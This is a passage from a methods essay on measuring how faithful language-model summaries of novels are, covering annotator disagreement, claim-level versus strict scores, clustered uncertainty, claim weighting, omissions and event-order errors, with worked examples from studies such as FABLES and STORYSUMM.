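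Missed errors affect a claim-level score much less than a summary-level one. The 96 summaries contain 568 sentences. If the first group missed one unfaithful sentence in each of the 25 extra summaries, the share of faithful sentences would fall by only 4.4 percentage points, while the share of faithful summaries fell by 26. The first group may have missed more sentences than this, because some summaries could contain several unfaithful ones.

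The expanded labels are also uncertain. The researchers had passed 11 of the summaries that the first group rejected, and they accepted those rejections without the review they gave to the third protocol. Some of these rejections may reflect strict annotators rather than errors in the summaries. But each protocol found errors that the others missed, so a fourth might well find more. Automatic checkers are also scored against human labels, so a checker that finds an error the annotators missed is penalized for it.

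### When model suggestions mislead annotators

GPT-4's suggestions helped annotators find more errors, but also led them to reject faithful summaries. Annotators who saw the suggestions rejected 36 summaries that annotators without them had passed. The published figures imply that 21 of these were unfaithful and 15 were faithful.

The prompt made such mistakes likely because it required GPT-4 to name a possible inconsistency even when the summary had none. Subbiah and colleagues recommend this kind of protocol when the priority is to find as many errors as possible, with a separate review to remove false reports.

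In a trial with 33 of the summaries, annotators who read a critique by Claude before labelling were less accurate than those who worked unaided. Each group judged 21 summaries faithful, but according to the expanded labels, 16 of those 21 were unfaithful in the group that read critiques, compared with 13 in the unaided group. In one critique, Claude identified a real error but called it minor and concluded that the summary was consistent with the story. A model's overall verdict can reassure annotators who should be looking for problems.

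These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models should make better suggestions, but annotators may defer to them more. This is another reason for annotators to record a label before seeing any suggestions.

### Differences between groups of annotators

The platform used to hire annotators can affect the score more than the choice of model. Before their main experiment, Subbiah and colleagues asked four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and four from Upwork to label summaries. A summary passed if at least three of the four accepted it. The MTurk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork workers 64% and the researchers 45%.

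The last two figures match the results for the 33 summaries in the trial above, not the full 96, so the percentages are uncertain. Only 8 of those 33 summaries (24%) were faithful by the expanded labels, so even the researchers had been too lenient.

Krishna and colleagues found a similar gap in a test where they had altered half the clauses and so knew the correct labels. MTurk workers with good approval records labelled 62% of the clauses correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.15. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience labelled 90% correctly, and their kappa was 0.71.

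A screening test reduces the problem but does not remove it. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) re-examined 108 errors that crowdworkers had marked in texts generated from data, and judged only 45.3% of the annotations correct, even though the workers had passed a qualification task. These workers reported many errors that were not there, whereas the MTurk workers in STORYSUMM missed nearly all the real ones. A screening test therefore needs both faithful and unfaithful claims, with separate results for each.

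### Disagreement over interpretation

Some disagreements remain even when everyone reads carefully. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied these disagreements in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, using the STORYSUMM stories. In one story, strange figures take someone away, and the summary describes an alien abduction. Many readers find this obvious, while others object that the story never identifies the figures as aliens.

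The researchers sorted such claims into four types:

- **Wording:** the summary uses a word that partly matches the story but could mean something else.
- **Detail:** the summary adds a small, plausible assumption.
- **Causation:** the summary leaves out steps that explain why something happened.
- **Explicit:** the summary states as fact something that the story only implies or deliberately leaves open.

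Wording was the most common type of ambiguity and "explicit" the least common, so most of the ambiguity came from how the summaries were written rather than from the author's intentions. Summaries written by people contain ambiguity too. All three annotators agreed on 76% of claims from graduate students' summaries and 73% of claims from models' summaries, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

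To test whether ambiguity causes disagreement, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite clear claims to be ambiguous and ambiguous claims to be clear. All three annotators agreed on 27% of the ambiguous versions and 56% of the clear ones. Annotators' mistakes caused many of the disagreements over clear claims, so better wording reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

Rewriting claims from the original summaries had a similar effect. Full agreement rose from 36% to 57%, and the share of claims that at least two annotators accepted rose from 20% to 89%. The rewritten claims no longer represent the original summaries, but they help identify ambiguous claims and show what annotators disagree about.

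Other work suggests that differences between readers are often consistent. In *ARGUS* (2026), seven students judged whether online comments contained stories. Agreement was only fair overall, but Fleiss' kappa reached 0.50 and 0.61 within groups of students who had similar views. Some students were also consistently stricter than others. A study of book summaries could measure strictness by having every annotator label the same claims about a short story, which takes far less time than reading a second novel.

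Claims about a story's structure can also be open to interpretation. For *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three annotators marked the stages of stories, including whether each story began in a stable situation or in disruption. They often reached different but valid readings of the same text. Careful readers could also disagree about a book summary's claim that "the story opens in a time of peace".

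### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

A kappa gives no indication of why annotators disagree, but the evidence and reasons they recorded often show the cause.

| Cause | How to recognize it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One annotator accepts the correction as soon as someone points out the passage. | A screening test, and planted errors during the work |
| Memory | An annotator remembers an event differently from the text. | Rereading the scene, and recorded evidence |
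| Interpretation | Both cite the same passage but draw different conclusions. | Discussion, then an "ambiguous" label if both readings are reasonable |
| Unclear guidelines | Both agree about the book but choose different labels. | A new rule, applied to all similar claims |
| Badly split claims | They disagree about what the claim means. | Correcting the claim against the summary, then labelling it again |

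Finding unclear guidelines takes the least effort during a pilot. Two annotators can label about 30 claims about a short story separately and then compare their reasons. If they agree that a character leaves home but disagree about whether a wrong date makes the claim "contradicted" or "partial support", the rule for wrong dates needs revising. The pilot claims should not count towards the published agreement rate, because the annotators have already discussed them.

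For the main study, second annotators can label a small sample of claims from each book, which takes less work than labelling everything twice. Estimating an agreement rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 claims. Six claims from each of 26 books would give 156 and show more about how readers differ than 115 claims from two books. The sample must include claims that the first annotator accepted, because checking only the rejected ones cannot reveal errors the first annotator missed.

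The overlap between two groups of annotators also gives a rough estimate of how many unfaithful summaries both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. In STORYSUMM, the sentence-level annotators found 35 unfaithful summaries and the researchers found 43, with 24 in common. If the two groups found errors independently, the total would be about 35 × 43 / 24 = 63. Together they found 54, so they missed about nine. The annotators with GPT-4's suggestions found another six. The estimate is usually too low, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

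When two annotators disagree, a third person can adjudicate. The adjudicator should see both annotators' reasons and the book. If nobody else has read the book, the two annotators can discuss the claim with the text open. Studies should still report agreement from before the discussion. In STORYSUMM, the researchers eventually agreed on every summary, but their initial agreement of 46% is a better guide to how hard the task was.

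Adjudicators do not always agree either. Cecil and Freedman had medical experts and fact-checkers review passages where annotators disagreed or where there was some other sign of an error. Two medical experts reviewing the same passage disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. The adjudicators confirmed many errors that the first annotators had missed, but a different adjudicator would have produced a somewhat different list of errors.

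Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used a procedure that helps to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. They took 1,749 examples that people had already labelled for other fact-checking studies, and used language models to select 344 suspicious ones. For each of these, two researchers judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable. Their answers matched for only 52.4% of the 344, so they rechecked many of the mismatches in case one of them had made a careless mistake. They concluded that 6.7% of the 1,749 labels were wrong and 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous. The true figures may be higher, since nobody reviewed the examples that the models did not flag.

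Annotators of book summaries can judge both which label is right and whether a careful reader could choose another. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) shows that people can learn to identify ambiguity fairly reliably. Linguists marked ambiguous sentences in summaries of meetings, and two experts made the final decisions. Cohen's kappa was about 0.73 for whether a sentence was ambiguous.

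Agreement also rises when annotators compare a faulty summary with a sound one. Two researchers doing this for *LongNovel* reached an agreement of 0.902. Kappa ranged from 0.82 for errors in the order of events to 1.0 for several other types, including wrong numbers. But the design filtered out ambiguous cases, and the annotators knew that each pair contained one faulty summary. Someone checking a new summary does not know whether it contains an error and has no correct version to compare it with.

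## Turning labels into a score

The usual score for a summary is the share of its claims that are correct. If *c* of its *n* claims are correct:

claim-level score = *c* / *n*

The strict alternative passes or fails the whole summary, and one bad claim is enough to fail it:

strict score = 1 if *c* = *n*, otherwise 0

If a correct claim is worth 1 and any other claim 0, the claim-level score is the mean of these values and the strict score is their minimum. A summary with 23 correct claims out of 24 has a claim-level score of 96% and a strict score of zero.

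There are two ways to combine a model's results on many summaries into one score. Krishna and colleagues average the summaries' scores, so every summary counts equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, describes dividing the number of supported facts in all the texts by the total number of facts, which gives longer texts more influence. Kim and colleagues also pool the claims for each model. Suppose a model gets 5 of 10 claims right in one summary and 38 of 40 in another. The average of the two scores is 72.5%, but the pooled score is 43/50 = 86%.

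### One set of labels, three scores

The percentages below are calculated from the label counts that Kim and colleagues published for FABLES. The summaries are from early 2024, so the ranking of the models is out of date, but the effect of the scoring rule is not specific to those models.

| Model | Faithful | Unfaithful | Partial support | Can't verify | Only "faithful" counts as correct | Partial support also counts | Partial and unverifiable claims dropped |
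|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 528 | 23 | 40 | 3 | 88.9% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4 | 534 | 31 | 108 | 9 | 78.3% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 437 | 43 | 68 | 15 | 77.6% | 89.7% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 432 | 68 | 79 | 25 | 71.5% | 84.6% | 86.4% |
| Mixtral | 491 | 83 | 122 | 19 | 68.7% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| All models | 2,422 | 248 | 417 | 71 | 76.7% | 89.9% | 90.7% |

The same labels can therefore give a score of about three-quarters of claims correct or about nine-tenths. Claude 3 Opus comes first under every rule, but its lead over GPT-4 shrinks from 10.6 percentage points to 1.5 when partial support counts as correct. This also moves Mixtral ahead of GPT-3.5, because 17% of Mixtral's claims had partial support, compared with 13% of GPT-3.5's.

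Which model scores higher can depend on how much credit partly true claims get. At half a point each, GPT-3.5 leads Mixtral by 78.1% to 77.2%. They tie at about 0.72 of a point, and Mixtral leads above that. The data give no reason to prefer one value over another. It is best to count only fully correct claims in the main score, since the book does not support a partly true claim as written. Publishing all the label counts lets readers apply a different rule.

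Dropping the uncertain claims is harder to defend, because it removes 488 of the 3,158 claims (15%) and doesn't penalize a model for a wrong detail or for a statement that nobody can check. A better way to handle unverifiable claims is to calculate the score twice, first counting all of them as correct and then counting none of them as correct. This gives a range of 71.5% to 75.7% for GPT-3.5 and 88.9% to 89.4% for Claude 3 Opus.

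The paper reports that 90.9% of Claude 3 Opus's claims are faithful, instead of 88.9%, because it leaves out the two books for which the model refused to merge its chunk summaries. Going by the published percentages, the remaining 24 summaries contained 571 claims, 519 of them faithful and 12 unfaithful. The two failed outputs would then account for 23 claims, 9 of them faithful and 11 unfaithful, so nearly half of the model's unfaithful claims came from texts that were not really summaries. Leaving them out is reasonable, but the other models' percentages still cover all 26 books, so the models are compared on slightly different sets of books. The paper also ranks GPT-4 Turbo second, although GPT-4 has a slightly higher share of faithful claims.

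### How rare a clean summary is

According to an appendix to FABLES, only 4 of the 130 summaries (3%) were wholly faithful, although a footnote gives the number as five. GPT-3.5 wrote two of the four, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral wrote one each. Claude 3 Opus had the best claim-level score but wrote none of the four, so it ties for last place when models are ranked by their number of wholly faithful summaries. With so few of these summaries, this ranking means very little. In the worst summaries, up to two-thirds of the claims were unfaithful or only partly supported.

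Clean summaries quickly become rare as the number of claims grows. If each claim is independently correct with probability *p*, a summary with *n* claims is clean with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Share of claims correct | 10 claims | 24 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 29% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 79% | 61% |

A typical FABLES summary had 24 claims. For half of such summaries to have no incorrect claims, about 97% of claims would have to be correct. The strict score therefore depends heavily on length. It is also sensitive to annotators' mistakes. If annotators wrongly reject 2% of correct claims, only 62% of perfect 24-claim summaries will pass.

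The strict score is more informative for accurate models. Raising the share of correct claims from 98% to 99% barely changes the claim-level score, but it raises the share of 24-claim summaries with no errors from 62% to 79%. The strict score also shows how often a reader can rely on a whole summary without checking it.

The formula also gives a rough test of whether errors are independent. For the four models other than Claude 3 Opus, it predicts about 0.2 clean summaries out of 104, but there were four. So errors must cluster, with some summaries having far fewer than their model's average. In those cases, the book may have been easy to summarize, the summary may have been vague, or the annotator may have been lenient.

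### Why an overall verdict is not a strict score

Asking people whether a whole summary is faithful would be quicker. In principle, their answers should match the strict score. *Averaging Bias* tested this on four collections of texts, mostly summaries of short documents, in which each text has a single label, faithful or unfaithful.

Five open-weight models (three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B) judged every sentence separately. The researchers combined the judgments for each summary by taking both the minimum (the strict rule) and the mean, then measured how well each result correlated with the existing label. If the labels follow the strict rule and the judges are accurate enough, the minimum should correlate better.

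The correlations in this table are for Qwen3-32B, the largest judge.

| Collection | Texts | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The researchers concluded that annotators tend to accept a summary when most of it is faithful, and called this averaging bias. A small gap between the correlations does not rule out this bias. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with perfect judges, the gap was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

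The manual review mentioned earlier drew on summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 40% in AggreFact-Other, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. Of the sentences reviewed, 77% (10 of 13) were unfaithful in AggreFact-CNN, 79% (22 of 28) in AggreFact-Other, 50% (5 of 10) in DiverSumm and 89% (24 of 27) in HaluEval. Many of the "faithful" labels were therefore wrong under the strict rule. These rates cover only sentences that all five judges had already flagged, so they don't show how common such errors are overall.

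#### Models as the yardstick

The correlations are weaker evidence than the manual review, because the judges' errors could produce the same pattern. A judge that wrongly rejects 10% of correct sentences will fail 65% of perfect ten-sentence summaries under the minimum rule, while the mean stays close to 0.9. The researchers therefore calculated how often a judge would have to be wrong before its errors could explain the result. The threshold was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For the other two collections, no error rate below 50% would explain it.

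The judges' estimated error rates ranged from 10% to 29%, all below the limit for the relevant collection, but each estimate came from only 25 summaries. According to the paper's text, every 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the limit, yet its detailed results show all five intervals for AggreFact-CNN extending above that collection's limit of 17.5%. The calculation also assumes that errors in different sentences are independent, which seems unrealistic given the clean summaries in FABLES.

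The source of the labels is a more serious problem. HaluEval has the clearest gap between the correlations, but no annotator judged its summaries. Its "faithful" items are the reference summaries that came with news articles, and ChatGPT wrote the unfaithful ones. Some of the references contain website text such as links to other stories, which the judges rightly flagged. Many labels in the other collections came from applying the strict rule to errors that annotators had marked in individual words or sentences. Those annotators never gave an overall verdict, so they may have missed errors rather than averaged over them.

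A second test avoids part of this problem by using labels that people gave to single sentences. The same judges checked the small claims within each sentence, and the mean again correlated better with people's labels than the minimum did in all ten combinations of judge and collection. For Qwen3-32B, the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.34 for the minimum on TofuEval, and 0.28 and 0.20 on MSumBench. Missed errors could still explain the pattern. Whether or not they do, a strict score should come from labels on separate claims, because a person's overall verdict is likely to be too lenient.

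### Uncertainty when claims share a book

GPT-3.5's score of 71.5% comes from 604 claims. If the claims were independent, the standard error would be √(0.715 × 0.285 / 604) = 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would be about ±3.6 points. But the claims come from only 26 books. A summary that confuses two characters may get several claims wrong at once, and a strict annotator affects the labels of every claim about a book.

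*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. Its remedy is the clustered standard error, which it describes as a "sliding scale". If the answers within a group are unrelated, the result is the same as for independent answers. If they are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation. For a pooled score, the formula is:

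clustered standard error = √(sum over books of *d*²) / *n*

Here *d* is the number of correct claims for a book minus the number expected at the model's overall score, and *n* is the total number of claims.

Suppose a model's summaries of five books have 24 claims each, of which 24, 23, 22, 20 and 11 are correct. The overall score is 100/120 = 83%, so we would expect 20 correct claims per book. The differences from 20 are 4, 3, 2, 0 and −9, and their squares add up to 110. The clustered standard error is √110 / 120 = 8.7 points, compared with 3.4 points if the claims were independent, and it is larger mainly because of the one bad summary.

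#### Resampling whole books

The bootstrap gives a similar result without a formula, and it also works for strict or weighted scores. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) describes a version for several texts by the same person. With books in place of people, it works like this:

1. Draw 26 books at random from the 26 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
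2. Keep all the claims for every book drawn.
3. Calculate the score.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

A hierarchical bootstrap also draws claims at random within each chosen book. Its intervals are wider because they account for chance in which claims were available. The extra draw makes sense if annotators labelled only a sample of each summary's claims. If they labelled every claim, resampling whole books is usually enough.

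*CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models mix Chinese and English in fiction, used this method to check GPT-5.6 Sol's notes on the characters, relationships and events in 36 model-written stories. Two people checked each of the 8,209 statements in the notes, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 98.4% of the statements were accurate, with a 95% interval of 97.9% to 98.9% from resampling whole stories.

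Treating the statements as independent would give an interval only about half as wide, from 98.1% to 98.7%. The 8,209 statements gave about as much precision as 2,300 independent ones would. They came from notes on stories of about 4,000 Chinese characters, so the high accuracy does not carry over to summaries of novels. Calculating an interval for those summaries still requires resampling whole works.

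The effect is smaller when groups are small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of models' research ideas, compared proposals in 200 groups of six pairs. Resampling whole groups widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, and the models' ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions.

#### Few books and fewer annotators

Twenty-six books is a small number for any of these methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals can be unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when questions come in groups. It favors a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy, scattered around an overall accuracy that the model estimates. With each book as a group, this would allow for a language model summarizing some novels much better than others. Otherwise, intervals from 26 books may be too narrow.

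FABLES also had only 14 annotators, so one unusually strict person could lower the scores for several books. Resampling annotators together with all their books would account for this, though the result would be rough with 14 groups.

When comparing two models, researchers should draw the same books for both and calculate the difference in scores each time. A difficult book then lowers both scores and affects the difference less. The 2.9-point gap between GPT-3.5 and Mixtral is too small to rank them in any case, because the margin of error on the difference would be about ±5 points even if all the claims were independent.

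### Giving important claims more weight

The usual score gives a claim about a newspaper's name the same weight as a claim about a murderer's identity. *OpenFActScore* lists equal weights among FActScore's basic assumptions and traces the choice to Krishna and colleagues, who pointed out that some statements matter more than others, but that importance is hard to define consistently and depends on what a reader wants.

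A weighted score divides the total weight of the correct claims by the total weight of all claims. The invented sentence about Mara, the ferry pilot, has five claims, and the first three are correct.

| Claim | Correct | Weights if guilt is the main theme | Weights if the ending matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara is a ferry pilot. | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Mara's brother drowns. | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Mara blames herself for her brother's drowning. | Yes | 3 | 2 |
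| Mara leaves the island in 1931. | No | 1 | 2 |
| Mara settles in Boston. | No | 2 | 3 |
| **Score** | 60% unweighted | 70% | 50% |

Two sensible readers can therefore give the same sentence scores 20 points apart, even though they agree on every label.

Giving every claim equal weight can also let minor details make up for serious errors. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tracked the scores of long answers claim by claim. When an answer got the key information wrong, its score started low but rose as the answer added correct minor details. If a summary of a detective novel got the victim, murderer and motive wrong in its first three claims and everything else right, it would score zero after three claims, 50% after six and 87.5% after 24.

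The paper also tried weights that fall steadily from the most important claim to the least. It left them out of its main measures because they assume that every claim matters more than the next one on the list, which is rarely true. A few broad levels are more realistic. Jiang and colleagues used three levels for switches between languages in a story:

- **Weight 1:** little or no consequence beyond the moment.
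- **Weight 2:** a clear change that affects the scene or what follows.
- **Weight 3:** a major change that persists or shapes much of the later story.

These levels would also suit claims about a plot. In CSWBench, using equal, milder or steeper weights changed the correlation with human ratings by only about 0.01. Weights may matter more for book summaries, where a single wrong claim can be about the central event.

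Another option is to infer importance from what several summaries have in common, as in the Pyramid method. *MAD-Fact* (2025) does this with answers from several models. It splits the answers into claims, merges those with the same meaning, and gives more weight to claims that appear in more answers. This requires no human judgment of importance, but if most models miss a crucial scene in a novel, the scene will get a low weight. For a book, it is better to have a reader assign the weights before seeing any labels, so that knowing which claims are wrong cannot influence the weights. The unweighted score should still be reported alongside the weighted one, because it involves one fewer subjective choice.

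### Summaries that score well by saying little

Even when claims are weighted, a model can raise its score by making only a few safe ones. One remedy is to measure recall as well. *Beyond Precision* (2026) compares each answer with a list of reference facts and calculates the share that it covers, with important facts counting for more. Suppose a reader lists three key events in a novel with a weight of 3 each and six minor ones with a weight of 1 each. A summary that includes two key events and one minor one has a weighted recall of 7/15, or 47%. The paper then combines precision and recall into an F1 score.

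For a novel, someone who has read the book has to write the list, and another reader might choose different events. *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting long answers, uses a measure that needs no list. It sets a target of *K* correct claims. If *S* claims are correct:

recall at *K* = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1 at *K* combines this recall with ordinary precision. If the target *K* is 24, a summary that makes only six claims, all correct, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 25%, so its F1 is 0.40. A summary with 20 correct claims out of 24 has a precision and recall of 83%, so its F1 is 0.83.

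The measure changes one of the FABLES rankings. A larger share of GPT-3.5's claims were faithful, but Mixtral made more claims and averaged 18.9 faithful ones per summary, compared with 16.6 for GPT-3.5. With a target of 24, these averages give an F1 of about 0.73 for Mixtral and 0.70 for GPT-3.5, which puts Mixtral ahead.

The score depends on the chosen target and on how the sentences are split, because finer splitting produces more correct claims from the same text. The score also doesn't account for which facts a summary includes. A summary with 24 correct claims about minor characters would get a perfect score even if it never mentioned how the novel ends.

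## Which errors turn up and which a claim list cannot show

Two summaries with the same score can contain very different mistakes. One may get a few minor names wrong, while the other gives the main character the wrong motive. Sorting the false claims by subject shows this difference, but some faults never appear among the labelled claims.

### What the false claims are about

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the claims that annotators had labelled unfaithful, leaving out 42 whose labels needed clarification from the annotators.

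| Subject of the claim | Share of labels | Claim | Annotator's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character or relationship | 38.6% | Roman's father is pressing him to join the family business. | The father bribes people to get Roman his dream job. |
| Event | 31.5% | Maggie reunites with her old friends, who are also retired spies. | She does not reunite with them. |
| Cause or motive | 11.2% | A love story makes Jade curious about the house. | A dream makes her curious. |
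| Feature of the whole book | 11.2% | The narrative switches between worlds or viewpoints. | Almost all of it is from Aurelia's point of view. |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | Justine feels guilty about Amy's death. | She does not feel guilty. |

*(Claims and objections shortened.)*

The percentages are shares of labels, because one claim could have several labels. The claim about Maggie counts as an event (the reunion) and as a relationship (the friendship). A separate breakdown lists 127 labels for states and 101 for events, so up to 62% of the 205 claims involved a state and up to 49% involved an event.

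These shares do not show that models are worse at describing states than events. Kim and colleagues did not sort the correct claims this way, and if about 39% of all claims were about states, the share among false claims would only reflect what summaries contain. They also left out the 417 partly supported claims, which outnumber the unfaithful ones. Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two least faithful models, wrote 61% of the unfaithful claims, so the table mostly describes their mistakes.

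Knowing what evidence is needed to reject a claim helps in planning the work. One passage was enough for 36.8% of the labels. For example, a summary of *The Guest* places a gathering at Victor's house, but the book states that it is at Helen's. Another 50.2% required indirect reasoning, either combining several passages or arguing that the book offers no support for the claim. The remaining labels depended on a subjective judgment (7.2%) or on information from outside the book (5.7%).

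A single passage was enough to settle 46.5% of the labels for claims about events, but only 30.6% of those for claims about causes and 16.7% of those for claims about features of the whole book. This supports using keyword search to check events and rereading scenes to check motives.

*LongNovel* classifies errors by what went wrong instead of by subject. Its eight types include wrong numbers, wrong times, wrong causes and invented events. The researchers planted many of these errors to get a balanced mix, so their frequencies don't show how often models make each kind. The types are still useful as a second label alongside a claim's subject. For example, "Mara leaves the island in 1931", from the invented novel about the ferry pilot, is a claim about an event, but the error is in the date.

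### Omissions

An annotator can label only what the summary contains. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a summary can be factually supported and still omit a decision or condition that the source's meaning depends on.

Kim and colleagues therefore asked annotators to comment freely on each list of claims, including on major omissions, the order of events and the emphasis. They then coded the comments. The table shows the share of each model's summaries that drew a complaint and the share of its claims that were faithful.

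| Model | Faithful claims | Omissions | Wrong order | Too much emphasis on minor matters | Vague claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 52.0% | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 78.3% | 65.4% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 80.8% | 36.0% | 34.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 84.6% | 50.0% | 30.8% | 38.5% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 65.4% | 61.5% | 46.2% | 38.5% |

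*(The figures for Claude 3 Opus exclude the two books for which it refused to merge its summaries.)*

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were less than a point apart on faithfulness, but annotators complained about omissions in 65% of GPT-4's summaries and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims and the same omission rate as GPT-4. This may be partly because Mixtral and GPT-4 made the most claims per summary, which left less out but gave them more chances to be wrong.

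Missing events were the most common complaint, affecting 33% to 65% of summaries depending on the model. Missing details affected 17% to 38%, and missing characters 4% to 23%. One summary left out three of the main antagonists. An annotator who otherwise liked a summary by GPT-4 Turbo noted that it omitted a scene in which a character called Violet drinks a tea that causes an abortion.

These rates are less reliable than the faithfulness labels. The average summary is about 0.5% as long as the book, so it has to omit nearly everything, and a complaint reflects one reader's view of what matters. The comments ranged from 6 to 823 tokens. The shortest ones are too brief to list every omission, so a summary without a complaint may still have left out something important.

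A list of key events, like the one for measuring recall, makes the check more consistent. Its writer should finish it before seeing any summaries, because a summary can influence what seems important. The instructions for summarizing novels in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* suggest what to include:

- the main character's background and goal
- the stages of the main plot
- at least two turning points and their consequences
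- the main supporting characters and how their relationships with the main character change
- the ending.

The annotator marks each item as present, wrong or missing. The free comment is still useful, because the annotator can use it to report problems that nobody thought to put on the list.

Karkehabadi and colleagues propose an automatic test for a single fact. It replaces the fact in the source with alternatives of the same type, leaves the summary unchanged, and measures how much less probable the summary becomes according to a language model. If Mara's brother drowns in the novel and the test changes the drowning to a fire, a summary that mentions the drowning should become much less probable, while the probability of one that never mentions his death should change little. The main unsolved problem is semantic invariance, the requirement that rewording the source without changing its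 meaning should not affect the result. Someone also has to choose the facts to test, so the method does not replace the list of key events.

### Events in the wrong order

Checking a summary claim by claim can miss errors in the order of events, because rearranging the claims doesn't change the share that are correct. Suppose a summary says that Mara leaves the island, her brother drowns and she blames herself. In the novel, he drowns before she leaves. All three claims are correct, but a reader would probably conclude that he died because she left.

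Annotators found chronological errors in a third to three-fifths of each model's summaries. One GPT-3.5 Turbo summary, for example, puts Sally and Noah's marriage too early, although it happens at the end of the book. The true rates may be lower, because the annotators read the list of claims GPT-4 extracted from each summary, not the summary itself. If GPT-4 dropped a phrase such as "years earlier", a correct flashback would look like a mistake.

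A simple check uses the list of key events. The annotator numbers them in the order in which they happen, then writes down the order that the summary implies. Kendall's tau compares the two:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Six events form 15 pairs. If the summary puts the last event first and keeps the rest in order, five pairs are in the wrong order, so τ = (10 − 5) / 15 = 0.33. A perfect order gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

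A checker has to compare the order of a summary with the order of events in the story, which may differ from the order in which the book tells them. One novel in FABLES alternates between three stories, and a summary by GPT-4 Turbo told them one after another. The annotator noted this but still said that each story was in order. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used Kendall's tau to measure how closely summaries followed the order of the source text. Models followed it more closely than human writers did in all five collections tested, including one of Chinese web novels. Human writers seem more willing to rearrange material, so keeping the order of the text is not a sign of a better summary.

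### Too much about the ending

A summary can also include the right events but give them the wrong amount of space. Kim and colleagues found that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries overemphasized the end of the book, compared with 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. One complaint was that Claude's summary of *Divine Rivals* dwells on the last few chapters.

They suggested that models have trouble with long inputs, since both of these models received chunks of at least 100,000 tokens. But the percentages correspond to only about five summaries for one model and two for the other. An annotator made the same complaint about Mixtral, which received 2,048 tokens at a time, so long inputs cannot be the only cause.

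Better evidence comes from Hicke and colleagues, who compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 public-domain novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To match each summary sentence to the chapters it describes, they gave a model the numbered sentences of a summary and one chapter at a time, and asked which sentences described that chapter. GPT-OSS 120B, the model they chose for the full set, reached an F1 of 80% against human matches for four novels, compared with 22% for matching by shared words.

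The models' summaries emphasized the ends of the novels more than the Wikipedia summaries did. The tendency therefore persists in models later than those in FABLES, at least for classics. But Wikipedia's editors have their own preferences, so a difference from their summaries is not necessarily a fault.

Anyone who has already recorded a chapter for each correct claim can check whether the summary overemphasizes part of the book with almost no extra work. If a novel has 40 chapters of similar length and 9 of a summary's 24 claims come from the last four, those chapters make up 10% of the book but 37.5% of the claims. Endings usually deserve extra space, so a summary by a person who knows the book is a better standard than an even spread. If that person gives the last four chapters 20% of the claims, the model's share is still nearly twice as high.

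### True claims that mislead together

GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Divine Rivals* mentions Iris's letters to her pen pal, Carver, and her love for Roman, but omits that Carver and Roman are the same person. The claims about Carver and Roman can all be correct, yet someone who relied on the summary would think they were two different men. An annotator criticized a summary of the novel for this omission.

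A summary can also be mostly true and still fail to explain the plot. One annotator said that most of the claims in a GPT-4 summary were true, but that the summary skipped many important plot points and described the main characters badly. The annotator added, "If I hadn't read the book, I would not understand this summary."

Claim-by-claim labelling misses false impressions that statements create together, because annotators only judge each statement against the book. They should therefore also read the whole summary in its original prose and say what someone who trusted it would wrongly believe about the book.

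A more demanding test needs a second person who has not read the book. The annotator writes a few questions about the plot, such as "Who is Carver?" and "Why does Iris go to the front?", and the second person answers them from the summary alone. A wrong answer suggests that the summary is misleading, while "I can't tell" suggests that it left something out. Once the questions are written, the test takes only a few minutes per summary.

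### Results for newer models

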